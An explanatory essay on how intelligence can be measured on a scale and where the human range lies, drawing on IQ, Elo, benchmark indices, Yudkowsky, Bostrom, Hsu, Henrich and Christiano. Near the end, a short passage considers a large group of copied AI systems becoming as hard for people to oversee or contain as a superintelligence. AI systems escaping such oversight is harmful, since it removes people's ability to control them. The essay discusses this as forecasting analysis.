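# Where the human range ends on the intelligence scale and how superhuman ability is defined

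## What it means to place minds on a scale

Researchers, philosophers and forecasters who write about artificial intelligence often treat intelligence as a quantity that comes in levels. They place AI systems below, at or above human level, and argue about how far above it a machine could go. This assumes a scale of intelligence that includes a human range, the span from the weakest human performance to the best.

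Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system at roughly human level across most cognitive tasks. A system is superhuman at a stated task if it beats the best human performance under stated conditions. A superintelligence is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers differ on how much better it must be, and on whether to compare it with individual people or, as in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, with humanity's collective expertise.

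People who share this vocabulary do not always picture the same scale. In *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts an exchange about a diagram he had at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The diagram showed a line that started with a mouse, put the "village idiot" right next to Einstein, and continued far past both men. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, told him that Einstein should be way off on the right.

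The line had no units, so neither man had made a measurement that the other could correct. When the story appeared online, a commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias guessed that Hofstadter might have rated chimpanzees' intelligence higher than Yudkowsky did, or might have wanted Einstein to mark the last point on the line that stands for anything real. To do more than guess, we need to know what distance on the line measures.

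### Kinds of scale

The usual terms for this question come from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. A British scientific committee had debated for seven years, with little progress, whether human sensation can be measured. In response, Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, defined measurement as assigning numerals to things by a rule, and argued that different rules produce different kinds of scale. We can identify the kind of scale by how far we can change its numbers without losing the information they represent.

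An ordinal scale only ranks things. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where the harder of two stones is the one that scratches the other. Geologists give diamond a 10, corundum a 9 and topaz an 8. They could use 1,000, 9 and 8.5 instead, and the ranking would be the same. The difference between 10 and 9 therefore doesn't measure how much harder diamond is than corundum.

On an interval scale, equal steps represent equal changes in what is measured. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same change as going from 20 to 30, and in Fahrenheit both steps are 18 degrees. But the zero point is a convention, so 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, and their ratio is no longer two to one.

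"Twice as much" has meaning only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Length, weight and counts use ratio scales. A four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank, and this is still true if you measure both in feet.

Hofstadter and Yudkowsky would both put the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein in the same order, so they don't disagree on an ordinal scale. They disagree about the size of the gaps, and comparing gaps requires at least an interval scale. The claim that some future machine will be a thousand times smarter than a human requires a ratio scale.

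Stevens thought that psychologists assess intelligence on ordinal scales meant to approximate interval ones, and that they could do without a definition of zero intelligence. His reason was that human attributes usually exist in a degree that is large compared with the range of their variation. This implies that the human range is narrow compared with the distance down to zero, but he made the claim in passing and gave no evidence for it.

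Statisticians have long had reservations about this scheme. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) object that Stevens used it to forbid useful calculations, and that real data often fit none of his categories. Percentages are one of their examples, because they can't go below 0 or above 100. Most scores on AI benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that developers use to test their systems, are percentages. The objection is a good argument against rules about which statistics a researcher may compute, but it doesn't show how large a gap is when only the order has been observed.

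### IQ

An IQ score starts as a rank. The publisher of a test gives it to a large sample of people, the norming group, and then spreads their results along a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation is a measure of spread: on a bell curve about 68% of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean, here between 85 and 115. If a person's rank corresponds to a point z standard deviations above the mean, the score is

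IQ = 100 + 15z.

Both constants are conventions. *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients*, a medical review that combined results from several tests, lists a standard deviation of 15 for the Wechsler scales and 16 for the Stanford-Binet.

The psychologist Richard Haier points out in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)* (2014) that someone with an IQ of 130 is not 30% smarter than someone with an IQ of 100. The scores mean only that the first person is in the top 2% of the population and the second is in the middle. He adds that a three-point gain means something different for a person who starts at 133 than for one who starts at 100.

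Beaujean, Benson and colleagues (2018), in *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, are stricter and call the scores ordinal "at best". They conclude that it would be very hard to show that the step from 65 to 80 is the same increase in ability as the step from 100 to 115, because a standard deviation is not a unit. It is the spread of scores in whichever group the publisher tested, whereas a kelvin is a fixed amount of temperature. Haier uses the word "interval" for IQ but also describes the scores as estimates of relative rank, so his view differs from theirs in little more than the label.

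The highest-ranking person among 8 billion would have an IQ of about 195 on a test with a standard deviation of 15. That score is about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, the point on the bell curve beyond which only one eight-billionth of the area remains. It is an extrapolation, because no norming group is remotely that large. On a test with a standard deviation of 16, the same person would score about 201. If the Earth held 80 billion people, the top score on the 15-point scale would rise to about 200, even if no one's ability changed.

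An IQ score expresses only a person's rank within a population. An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the mean, which on a bell curve corresponds to roughly one person in 10^784. No population could be that large (the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms), so the score doesn't correspond to any rank. A writer who credits a future machine with an IQ of 1,000 presumably has some very large advantage in mind, but an IQ score can't express it.

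Haier thinks that serious work on raising intelligence requires a ratio scale for measuring it, and that none exists yet. One candidate he discusses is Arthur Jensen's proposal to time people in milliseconds on simple standard tasks. A scale in milliseconds has a true zero, but it measures speed on those tasks, and treating that speed as a measure of intelligence would require a further argument.

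### Elo ratings and item response models

Chess players have a scale on which distances do mean something. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, set so that the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. For d = 400 the exponent is −1, so the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91: the stronger player should take about 91 points from 100 games. A gap of 200 points gives 0.76, and a gap of zero gives 0.5. The international chess federation works from printed tables, to which, according to FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, the formula is a close approximation.

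The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so a player rated 1400 should do as well against one rated 1000 as a player rated 2800 does against one rated 2400. In this one sense, equal gaps are equal anywhere on the scale. The zero point has no meaning, because adding 500 points to every rating would not change any prediction. The regulations that FIDE (2023) approved describe the scale as arbitrary.

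Very large gaps are hard to observe directly. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* gives the example of a grandmaster rated 2650 playing someone rated 1900. The grandmaster's expected score is already 100%, so further wins add no information. The distance from a beginner to a world champion is therefore inferred from a chain of games between players of intermediate strength.

Item response models, which psychologists use to analyse tests, apply the same idea with a question in the place of the opponent. In the simplest version each test-taker has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty b, and

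probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% if their ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 88% if it is two units above. This is the same curve that Elo ratings use, with one unit equal to about 174 Elo points. The statistician doesn't know the abilities or the difficulties beforehand and estimates both from the record of who answered which questions correctly. Questions that few people get right receive high difficulty estimates, and people who get those questions right receive high ability estimates.

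In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of this type to AI systems, using whole benchmarks in place of single questions and giving each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty. They obtained one capability number for each of 179 AI models from 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. The data don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a commonsense-reasoning test, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes a running version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. It warns that the absolute values are meaningless, but says a ten-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

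The distance between two minds on the scale depends on the test. Suppose Ben gets 50% of vocabulary questions and 50% of puzzles right, while Ann gets 88% and 62%. The simple model puts Ann 2 units above Ben on a test made only of vocabulary, but only half a unit above him on a test made only of puzzles. A mixed test will give something in between, and no particular mixture is the correct one for measuring the real distance.

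The shape of the curve is also a choice. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, and found that it fits their data about as well as the S-shaped curve. But the two can give very different distances between scores. Within one benchmark, a rise from 90% to 99% is more than six times as long as a rise from 50% to 59% on the S-curve, while on the straight line both rises are the same length.

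In practice, the choice of benchmarks doesn't matter very much when comparing AI models. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and refitted their statistical model a hundred times, their estimate of yearly progress mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units, with a median of 0.54. AI models resemble one another, and a test that is hard for one tends to be hard for another.

The problem is far worse when humans are placed on the same scale. In *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to add human groups to Epoch's index. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as those in the ARC-AGI benchmark and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many AI models do the reverse, and a single number per test-taker cannot reproduce both patterns. For its single-scale version, the lab left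 out eight benchmarks that people find easy. That may have been sensible, but it makes the human position on the scale depend on which tests the lab chose to keep.

### Performance, rank and effort

All of these numbers measure how well someone performs, either outright or compared with others. People who argue about AI often care more about how hard it would be to build a machine that performs as well. For this reason, *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the future of AI, separates performance from development effort. The "distance" between two minds can therefore mean a difference in performance, in rank (which is what IQ records), or in the effort needed to build a machine that matches each.

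The gap between two people can look very different depending on whether it is measured by performance, rank or design. AI Impacts estimates that the fastest sprinters run 100 metres at about twice the speed of mediocre runners. Speed is a true ratio scale, so this is a twofold difference in performance, but in rank it spans billions of people, from somewhere in the middle of humanity to the very top. The two runners' bodies are also built to nearly the same plan, so an engineer who could make the slower one would probably have done most of the work needed to make the faster one.

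In other traits too, people who are far apart in rank can be close in performance. A comment in the online discussion *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* cites David Wechsler's 1935 work on human capacities that have a true zero. The best and the worst person in a thousand often differ by a factor of only two or three.

Yudkowsky was arguing about design, or what he called the "brain-design-distance" between Einstein and the village idiot. He wrote that both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Hofstadter's remark makes most sense as a judgment about performance, about what Einstein could do that almost nobody else could. If so, Yudkowsky and Hofstadter could both be right, because they meant different kinds of distance. But a list of shared parts isn't enough to show that two designs are close, since mice have all three parts too, as a commenter on Overcoming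 Bias pointed out.

Even if two minds have similar designs, getting from one to the other may not be easy. AI Impacts observes that breaking a random piece of a machine often makes it worse, but that this does not show that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random piece would improve it. A brain-dead person's brain can have nearly the same architecture as a healthy one, but this does not imply that the step from an AI at the brain-dead level to one at the healthy level is small.

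Finally, effort depends on whose effort one counts. According to AI Impacts, chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from an Elo rating of 1300, a weak club player's level, to 2800, a world champion's. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, went from random moves to well beyond the best humans within hours, covering the earlier programs' entire Elo climb and more. The forty years count human research, while the hours count only computing time on many specialised chips. AlphaZero's designers could use that computing time only because much of the earlier research already existed.

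## The view that the human range is narrow and far from the top

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on Read the Sequences, has two diagrams of intelligence. The first is a line with the village idiot at the left end and Einstein at the right. He thinks intelligence looks like this in everyday life, where we deal socially only with human minds. The second is a line that is mostly empty space to the right of Einstein, and Hofstadter objected to it.

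The second diagram combines two independent claims. The first is that all humans are close together compared with the distance from any of them to a chimpanzee, and the second is that there is far more room above Einstein than below him. Humans could be close together at the very top of the scale, or they could be spread widely across it and still be far from the top.

Yudkowsky's examples of what belongs at the far right of the diagram come from science fiction. He names the Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet, and admits that arguing from such examples is a fallacy, "generalization from fictional evidence". The diagram therefore needs other arguments to support it, and he and others developed most of these later.

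### Later versions of the diagram

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought this view to a much larger readership in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that, on a less parochial view, a dumb person and a clever one have "nearly indistinguishable minds", and that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". Brundage's review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), notes that Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in suggesting that Einstein is closer to the village idiot than to a superintelligence.

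In a 2015 talk, which Haas (2015), in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, quotes at length, Bostrom added a timetable. AI reaches the level of a mouse after many years of hard work, that of a chimpanzee after many more, and that of the village idiot after more still. "A few moments later" it is beyond the physicist Edward Witten. This is a prediction about the speed of engineering, and the diagram alone doesn't imply it, because a short distance can take a long time to cross. (The history of game-playing programs is one test of it, and the next section takes that up.)

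The view takes a different form in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the book's online supplement, they accept that intelligence isn't one number. But they point out that humans have still far surpassed chimpanzees, and they think a similar gap could open between AI and humans.

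Yudkowsky and Soares explain such gaps by thresholds. Another page of the supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, compares intelligence to a nuclear reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one further neutron on average and runs away if each produces slightly more. A little more uranium is enough to make the difference, with no change in the physics. They think that hominid brains, which grew by small steps, crossed a threshold of this kind. They add that their main argument doesn't depend on thresholds, since AI could also pass us gradually.

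### Shared brain design

Yudkowsky originally argued that the human range is narrow because Einstein and the village idiot have brains of the same design, with at most small genetic adjustments between them. Genetic comparisons give this some support. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), the physicist Stephen Hsu writes that two people differ at about 1 in 1,000 positions in the genome, and a person and a chimpanzee at about 1 in 100. But this is a crude measure, because most of those differences have no effect on the brain, and the count would be about the same for Einstein and the village idiot as for two people of equal ability.

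Yudkowsky also imagines a virus that kills so many people with high IQs that the whole distribution shifts down by one standard deviation, with a right-hand tail of the same shape. He thinks the next generation would still have physicists. Some would be people who in our world would have managed a McDonald's, but teachers would now see them as bright from an early age and educate them accordingly. If he is right, a good part of the gap in achievement between people comes from rank and schooling. But he gives no evidence for this, and the physicists in his scenario might do noticeably worse physics.

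The AI Impacts point about broken machines implies that humans' shared design doesn't make it easy to get an AI from the bottom of the human range to the top. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, compares the least able humans to rocket cars with broken fuel tanks. Repairing one might take an afternoon, but someone building a car from nothing who has just got it to two miles an hour could be two centuries of work away from a fast one. Grace suggests that the smartest humans may similarly be better copies of the shared design, without any improvement to the design itself.

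She also gives a reason to expect human ability to vary widely, no matter how hard it is to design a mind. Harmful mutations arise in every generation and natural selection removes them only slowly, so people carry different numbers of them. If these mutations cause much of the variation in intelligence, the size of the human range depends on how fast they arise and how strongly selection acts against them. An engineer could then learn very little from the range about the next improvement. Hsu's data suggest that this explanation of the variation is at least partly right, since he estimates that most of the variants behind normal differences in intelligence are fairly rare and slightly harmful. The shared-design argument therefore supports the diagram as a picture of how similar human brains are, but it supports Bostrom's timetable much less.

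### The first species to build a civilisation

*How intelligent are we?*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger bternarytau, sets out step by step the argument that Bostrom's remark about the stupidest possible species summarises. Evolution took about 50 million years and major changes in structure to turn the brains of rat-like animals into those of chimpanzees. It then took only about 5 million years and minor changes to produce human brains. Farming began roughly 12,000 years ago, and all of civilisation has come since. That is about a quarter of one per cent of those 5 million years, too short a time for evolution to have made us noticeably smarter.

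If a lower level of intelligence had been enough to build a civilisation, our ancestors would have reached that level earlier and civilisation would have started then. Its members would have been less intelligent than we are, and they would have been the ones asking how intelligent they were. Members of a young civilisation are therefore likely to be near the minimum intelligence needed to build one. It would be a strange coincidence if that minimum were also the maximum that physics allows.

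The argument is good, but the fossil record complicates it. Human brains reached roughly their present size about 300,000 years ago, and the wait for farming was some 25 times as long as the time since farming began. Something other than brain size had to come first, perhaps a large enough stock of inherited skills or the stable climate after the last ice age. This puts us somewhat above the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation. Brain growth had also mostly levelled off long before civilisation could interrupt it, whereas bternarytau pictures it as still under way when farming began.

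The argument also concerns the species as a whole. It implies that typical humans are only just clever enough to start a civilisation, but it doesn't establish how far above typical an Einstein might be. Hofstadter could accept every step and still place Einstein "way off on the right". The argument does support the diagram's other claim, that there is plenty of room above us.

### Limits on biological brains

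The most direct reason to expect that intelligence can go far beyond the human range is that brains work under restrictions that computers don't share. Writers on this subject most often mention the restriction imposed by birth. MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to the institute's views, explains that the human birth canal can only widen so far before it interferes with walking upright, and that this has limited the size of the brain. An AI developer who wants ten times the computing power can sometimes simply connect ten times as many chips.

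Energy also limits the human brain, which makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, roughly 20 watts. For most of our history, a brain that used more energy meant finding more food. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. MIRI concedes that computers are at present far less energy-efficient than brains, so the data centre doesn't do five million brains' worth of thinking, but a developer can pay for the extra electricity, while an animal couldn't find enough food to run such an inefficient brain.

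Signals in the brain are also slow. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at around 100 metres a second, while signals in an optical cable travel about two million times as fast. MIRI says that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. This ratio doesn't measure how much faster a machine could think. A Spectator review of the 2025 book reports the claim that a machine could do a thousand years of human thinking in a month, or 12,000 times human speed. The lower figure makes sense if a machine needs many switching operations to do the work of one neuron's firing.

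Yudkowsky adds in his 2008 essay that the brain never evolved to do the work we admire Einstein for. Most people find it hard to multiply two three-digit numbers in their head, even though trillions of synapses fire when they do it. He compares Einstein's achievement to building the fastest car ever made out of Jello.

Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* discusses whether brains made of neurons are already close to a physical limit. A larger brain needs longer connections, which take up space and delay signals, and thinner connections are less reliable. If brains are close to that limit, humans could be near the top of what biology can do, but machines might still far exceed them, as in the diagram.

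Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who raised a more serious difficulty for the view. Bengio thought that AI might one day face "a kind of wall" because the complexity of problems grows exponentially. He thought human intelligence may face the same wall, which could explain why whales and elephants aren't superintelligent even though their brains are bigger than ours. Elephants are a weak example because, although they have about three times as many neurons as humans, nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, and their cerebral cortex has only about a third as many as ours. But the general worry doesn't depend on elephants, and it would remain even with fast transistors or brains not limited in size by the birth canal.

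### Hsu's calculation

Hsu tries to estimate how far intelligence could exceed today's human range without a new kind of brain. He thinks that gene variants already present in the human population could combine to produce a person as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond a normal human.

The simplest version of the arithmetic starts with N gene variants that affect intelligence. Each has the same effect and acts independently of the others, and each person has a one-in-two chance of carrying the favourable version. The average person then has N/2 favourable versions, and the standard deviation is √N/2. A person with all N of them is N/2 above the average, so

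distance above the mean = (N/2) / (√N/2) = √N standard deviations.

Hsu estimates N at about 10,000. The average person would then have 5,000 favourable versions, with a standard deviation of 50. Someone six standard deviations above the mean, where Hsu tentatively places von Neumann, would have 5,300. The best possible combination has 10,000, which is 100 standard deviations above the mean. Nobody has ever had it, because the chance of getting it from an ordinary shuffle of genes is about one in 10^3010.

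The figure assumes that the two versions are equally common. Hsu's data suggest that harmful versions are fairly rare, and he also describes a model in which each of the 10,000 has a frequency of 10%. The average person in that model carries 1,000 harmful versions, with a standard deviation of 30. Removing all 1,000 gives an improvement of about 33 standard deviations, which is a third of the headline number but still more than five times von Neumann's distance from the mean. N is also uncertain. Hsu's sample of several thousand people was too small to measure it properly, and he treats 10,000 as closer to an upper bound. If N were 1,000, the equal-frequency model would give about 32 standard deviations.

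On the IQ scale, 100 standard deviations above the mean is a score of 1,600, which can't correspond to any rank in a population. It does have a meaning in Hsu's model, where a standard deviation is a fixed number of genetic variants. But it describes a real amount of ability only if each additional variant adds as much as the ones before it.

The main weakness of the calculation is its assumption that genetic effects keep adding up far beyond the current human range. Hsu supports the assumption with evidence that these effects mostly add up within existing populations. Relatives resemble each other in IQ roughly in proportion to the genes they share, and simple additive models predict milk yield in dairy cattle well. He also argues that when the variants that matter are rare, few people carry any particular pair of them, so interactions between variants contribute little to the differences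 between people. But these arguments only cover people and cattle that exist. In the rare-variant model, almost everyone alive carries between 800 and 1,200 harmful variants, and no one has observed what removing one more would do for a person with only 50.

Height shows how badly the extrapolation can fail. Hsu's estimate of about 10,000 variants covers height as well as intelligence. Men's heights have a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, so the same arithmetic gives a man 7 metres taller than average, or nearly 9 metres tall. His bones would break long before he reached that height, because weight grows with the cube of height and bone strength only with the square.

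Hsu's best reply comes from breeding. Breeders have selected maize for oil content for more than 100 generations, and the high-oil and low-oil strains now differ by about 32 of the original standard deviations. He also mentions that wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm chickens lay almost one a day. These results make it hard to believe that von Neumann was near the limit for a human brain. But the hens also illustrate the objection, because a hen's body needs about a day to form an egg, and breeders haven't got much past one egg a day, however many favourable variants they combine.

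This argument is in some tension with the one about birth and energy. If those constraints limit the brain severely, better genes can't take it anywhere near 33 standard deviations, let alone 100. If they don't, they are a poor explanation of why we aren't smarter. Either way there would be room above us, in better genomes or in machines, but it would be a mistake to give both arguments full weight.

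### Chimpanzees, small children and brain size

The gap between chimpanzee and village idiot matters as much as the right side of the diagram, because it is the only known example of a small change in a brain having enormous consequences. People who expect superintelligence often argue from it that another change of similar size could put AI as far above us as we are above chimpanzees.

A typical human brain has a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres, roughly three and a half times that of a chimpanzee's, which is a little under 400. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the human brain as a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware, with some differences in wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* they write that the human brain has no extra "be very smart" module, and that an observer who saw only the brains couldn't tell which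 species would walk on the moon.

Brain size can't be the whole explanation. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, and the novelist Anatole France, who won the Nobel Prize, had a brain of about 1,000 grams, roughly a quarter below the average for men.

The best-known attempt to find out what the larger brain gave us is *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition*, published in *Science* in 2007. Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could not yet read and had not been to school. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging the larger of two quantities or choosing the right tool. The others were social, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, following a person's gaze or working out what someone is trying to do.

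On the physical tasks, the children and chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On the social tasks, the children got about 74%, while the chimpanzees and orangutans got roughly a third. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on the physical tasks too.

The tie on physical tasks is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees, according to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007). Older children would have won easily, so the study is no evidence that adult humans and adult chimpanzees reason equally well about objects. The choice of age doesn't explain why children who only matched chimpanzees on physical tasks did so much better on social ones. Part of the reason may be that, as the primatologist Frans de Waal and others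 objected, human experimenters ran all the tests, so only the children were dealing with their own species.

### Cultural learning

Michael Tomasello, the psychologist who led the research group, concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from one another, and that much of the rest of human intelligence develops from these skills. Children pick up language, tools and number systems from adults, and each generation can add to what it received. Tomasello calls this a ratchet because improvements are rarely lost. Chimpanzees also learn from one another, but their techniques hardly accumulate.

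The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that individual humans, without the knowledge they inherit, are not much more intelligent than other apes. Much of his evidence comes from stranded explorers. The crew of John Franklin's 1845 Arctic expedition died after ice trapped their ships near King William Island, where Inuit families had long lived. The explorers Burke and Wills starved in the Australian interior in 1861 while eating nardoo, a local fern, because they didn't prepare it the way the Aboriginal people there did to make it safe. These men had ordinary human brains and plenty of motivation, but nobody had taught them how to survive in those places.

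On this explanation, civilisation accounts for most of the distance between a chimpanzee and a modern human on Yudkowsky's line. Reaching the moon, for example, took more than brainpower. A person who grew up without any culture would be much closer to the chimpanzee, though nobody knows how close.

There are good reasons not to fully accept Henrich's cultural explanation. Chimpanzees raised among humans have absorbed very little of the culture around them. In the 1970s a chimpanzee called Nim learned about 125 signs in a Columbia University project, but hardly combined them into anything like sentences. Toddlers can pick up a language because of something about their brains. Human brains also use a lot of energy and make childbirth dangerous, and natural selection wouldn't have kept enlarging them unless the extra size was useful. It may have been useful for learning from others, in which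 case the cultural explanation and the bigger-brain explanation describe the same event, a modest biological change that allowed knowledge to start accumulating.

### What natural selection favoured

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that humans are vastly better at technology than chimpanzees, but disputes what this implies about AI. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that chimpanzees are bad at science and technology because natural selection never favoured those abilities in them. A chimpanzee's success depends on finding food, mates and allies, so chimpanzees are probably far worse at technology than an animal with a brain of that size could be. The gap between chimpanzees and humans would be strong evidence that intelligence comes in jumps if selection had favoured technological skill all along and had produced almost none until brains tripled in size.

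Christiano thinks the jump came from a change in what evolution selected for. Once our ancestors had enough language and culture for these to be useful, being better at them became a large advantage, and the relevant abilities improved quickly. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every generation of systems useful, so he expects a somewhat less capable but still very useful AI to come before each highly capable one.

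A passage in Yudkowsky's 2008 essay suggests a reply. He wrote that humans are adapted to chase deer across the savanna and then argue for a larger share of the meat, not to do scientific research. If that is right, natural selection never favoured skill at physics in humans either, and that skill arose as a by-product of others. Similarly, developers who train an AI system to predict text or pass tests could also produce an ability they weren't aiming for. Christiano can answer that developers, unlike natural selection, check what their systems can do, and that they would notice and exploit a weak form of a valuable ability before a strong one emerged. Whether they would notice in time depends on how good their tests are.

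### Whether a jump of the same size could happen again

If a bigger brain was enough to separate us from chimpanzees, a bigger AI might be separated from us in the same way. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out how quickly developers can enlarge a model. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, is 1.8 trillion. That 1,200-fold increase is equivalent to multiplying a model's size by the ratio of a human brain to a chimpanzee's between five and six times. The comparison is loose, since a parameter isn't a neuron, but it suggests that enlarging a model by that ratio doesn't always produce a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans. The argument therefore needs a threshold at some particular point, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know where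 it is or what took humans past it.

If cultural learning made the difference, that jump can't simply repeat. Our ancestors went from inheriting almost no knowledge to inheriting a great deal. Language models start with much of humanity's written knowledge, and the supplement concedes that language and science may therefore not act as thresholds for AI. *Limits to Learning*, an essay that builds on Henrich, notes that crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins and octopuses all reached similar levels of intelligence from very different starting points. It concludes that a shortage of things to learn from limits a mind more than its raw power does. An AI that had absorbed everything humans know would then have to discover new things by experiment, and the time experiments take would often limit how fast it could learn.

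Yudkowsky and Soares suggest other candidates for a missing piece, such as long-term memory, the ability to keep learning after training, and AI systems that build better AI systems. Under Christiano's explanation, a sudden jump from any of these is less likely if developers are already working on it and get some benefit from partial success. An ability that is useless until it is nearly complete could still produce a sudden jump.

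The cultural explanation leaves one way for another large jump to happen. Humans pass on knowledge slowly, through years of speech, imitation and schooling, whereas developers can copy everything a trained AI has learned to a million other machines. A large group of AI systems, each no smarter than a capable human, might therefore accumulate knowledge much faster than any human society. In an exchange in *How Smart Are Humans?*, one participant argues that such a group would be equivalent to a single overwhelmingly intelligent AI, because people would find it just as hard to oversee or contain. Another mostly agrees, but thinks the group would become that hard to control only if its members could interact freely for a long time, which people may be able to prevent.

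## The view that the human range is wide

Unlike Yudkowsky, AI Impacts argues that, on tasks people care about, the human range is large compared with the space below it. This conflicts only with the part of his diagram that places the village idiot far above the mouse and close to Einstein, because the argument does not settle how much room there is above humans.

### Scores from zero to the top

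On most tasks, the range of human performance starts at zero. A person in a coma will fail at almost any cognitive task, and AI Impacts has the impression that people who can't do a task at all are usually at one end of a continuous spread of ability that reaches up to world champions. Even at recognising a cat, some people do only slightly better than a person in a coma.

AI Impacts gives no data for this impression. The human range is also wide almost by definition here, since any population that includes people in comas has a range that starts at zero. The group says it is more interested in where ordinary people fall between the worst performance and the best.

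Mathematics contests provide some evidence that the human range is wide. The Putnam is a very hard six-hour exam that undergraduates in North America choose to take. AI Impacts cites a year in which a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. According to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*, 4,335 students entered in December 2025. The top score was 110 out of 120, the average was about 10 and the median was 2.

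But a Putnam score of zero doesn't mean zero mathematical ability. If two people's abilities differ by 2 units in the simple item response model, the more able person gets about e² = 7.4 times as many questions right when the questions are far too hard for both. When the questions are far too easy for both, each gets nearly everything right. An examiner can therefore make one person's score about seven times the other's, or nearly equal to it, by changing the difficulty of the questions.

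### Output at work

Differences in what people produce are harder to dismiss. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley published counts of research laboratory staff's papers and patents. AI Impacts reports that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) uses Shockley's data to describe a typical laboratory, where more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years and a very small fraction wrote a major share of the papers. All these people were good enough to get a research job, so the range across all of humanity should be wider still.

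Shockley had an explanation for the pattern, which *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a blog post by an ecologist, sets out. To publish a paper, a researcher has to clear eight hurdles:

1. think of a good problem
2. work on it
3. recognise a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write up
5. write adequately
6. profit from criticism
7. submit the paper
8. persist with the changes a journal demands

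If p₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, p₂ the chance of clearing the second and so on, then

rate of publication ∝ p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈.

Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each of the eight steps will publish about 26 times as much (1.5⁸). A 33% advantage at each step is enough for a tenfold difference.

This weakens AI Impacts' use of Shockley's data. The online essay *Leaky Pipelines* presents the model as a challenge to the expectation that small differences in ability produce small differences in output. By the same reasoning, a large difference in output is poor evidence of a large difference in any underlying ability. AI Impacts itself says it isn't clear how much of the variation comes from general cognitive ability.

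Luck and fame also widen the distribution of outcomes. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) gives the example of a lottery, where winnings are extremely unequal even though every ticket has the same chance. Scientists tend to cite papers that other scientists already cite, so citations can be far more unequal than scientific ability. In a sample of start-ups funded by Y Combinator, about 1% of the founders held 80% of the equity.

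In many ordinary jobs the differences are much smaller. The best tenth of workers produce about a quarter of the output, so they are on average about three times as productive as everyone else. 80,000 Hours still thinks that luck can't explain all the differences in science, because high-school scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later publications, and early-career performance predicts lifetime publications even after allowing for luck.

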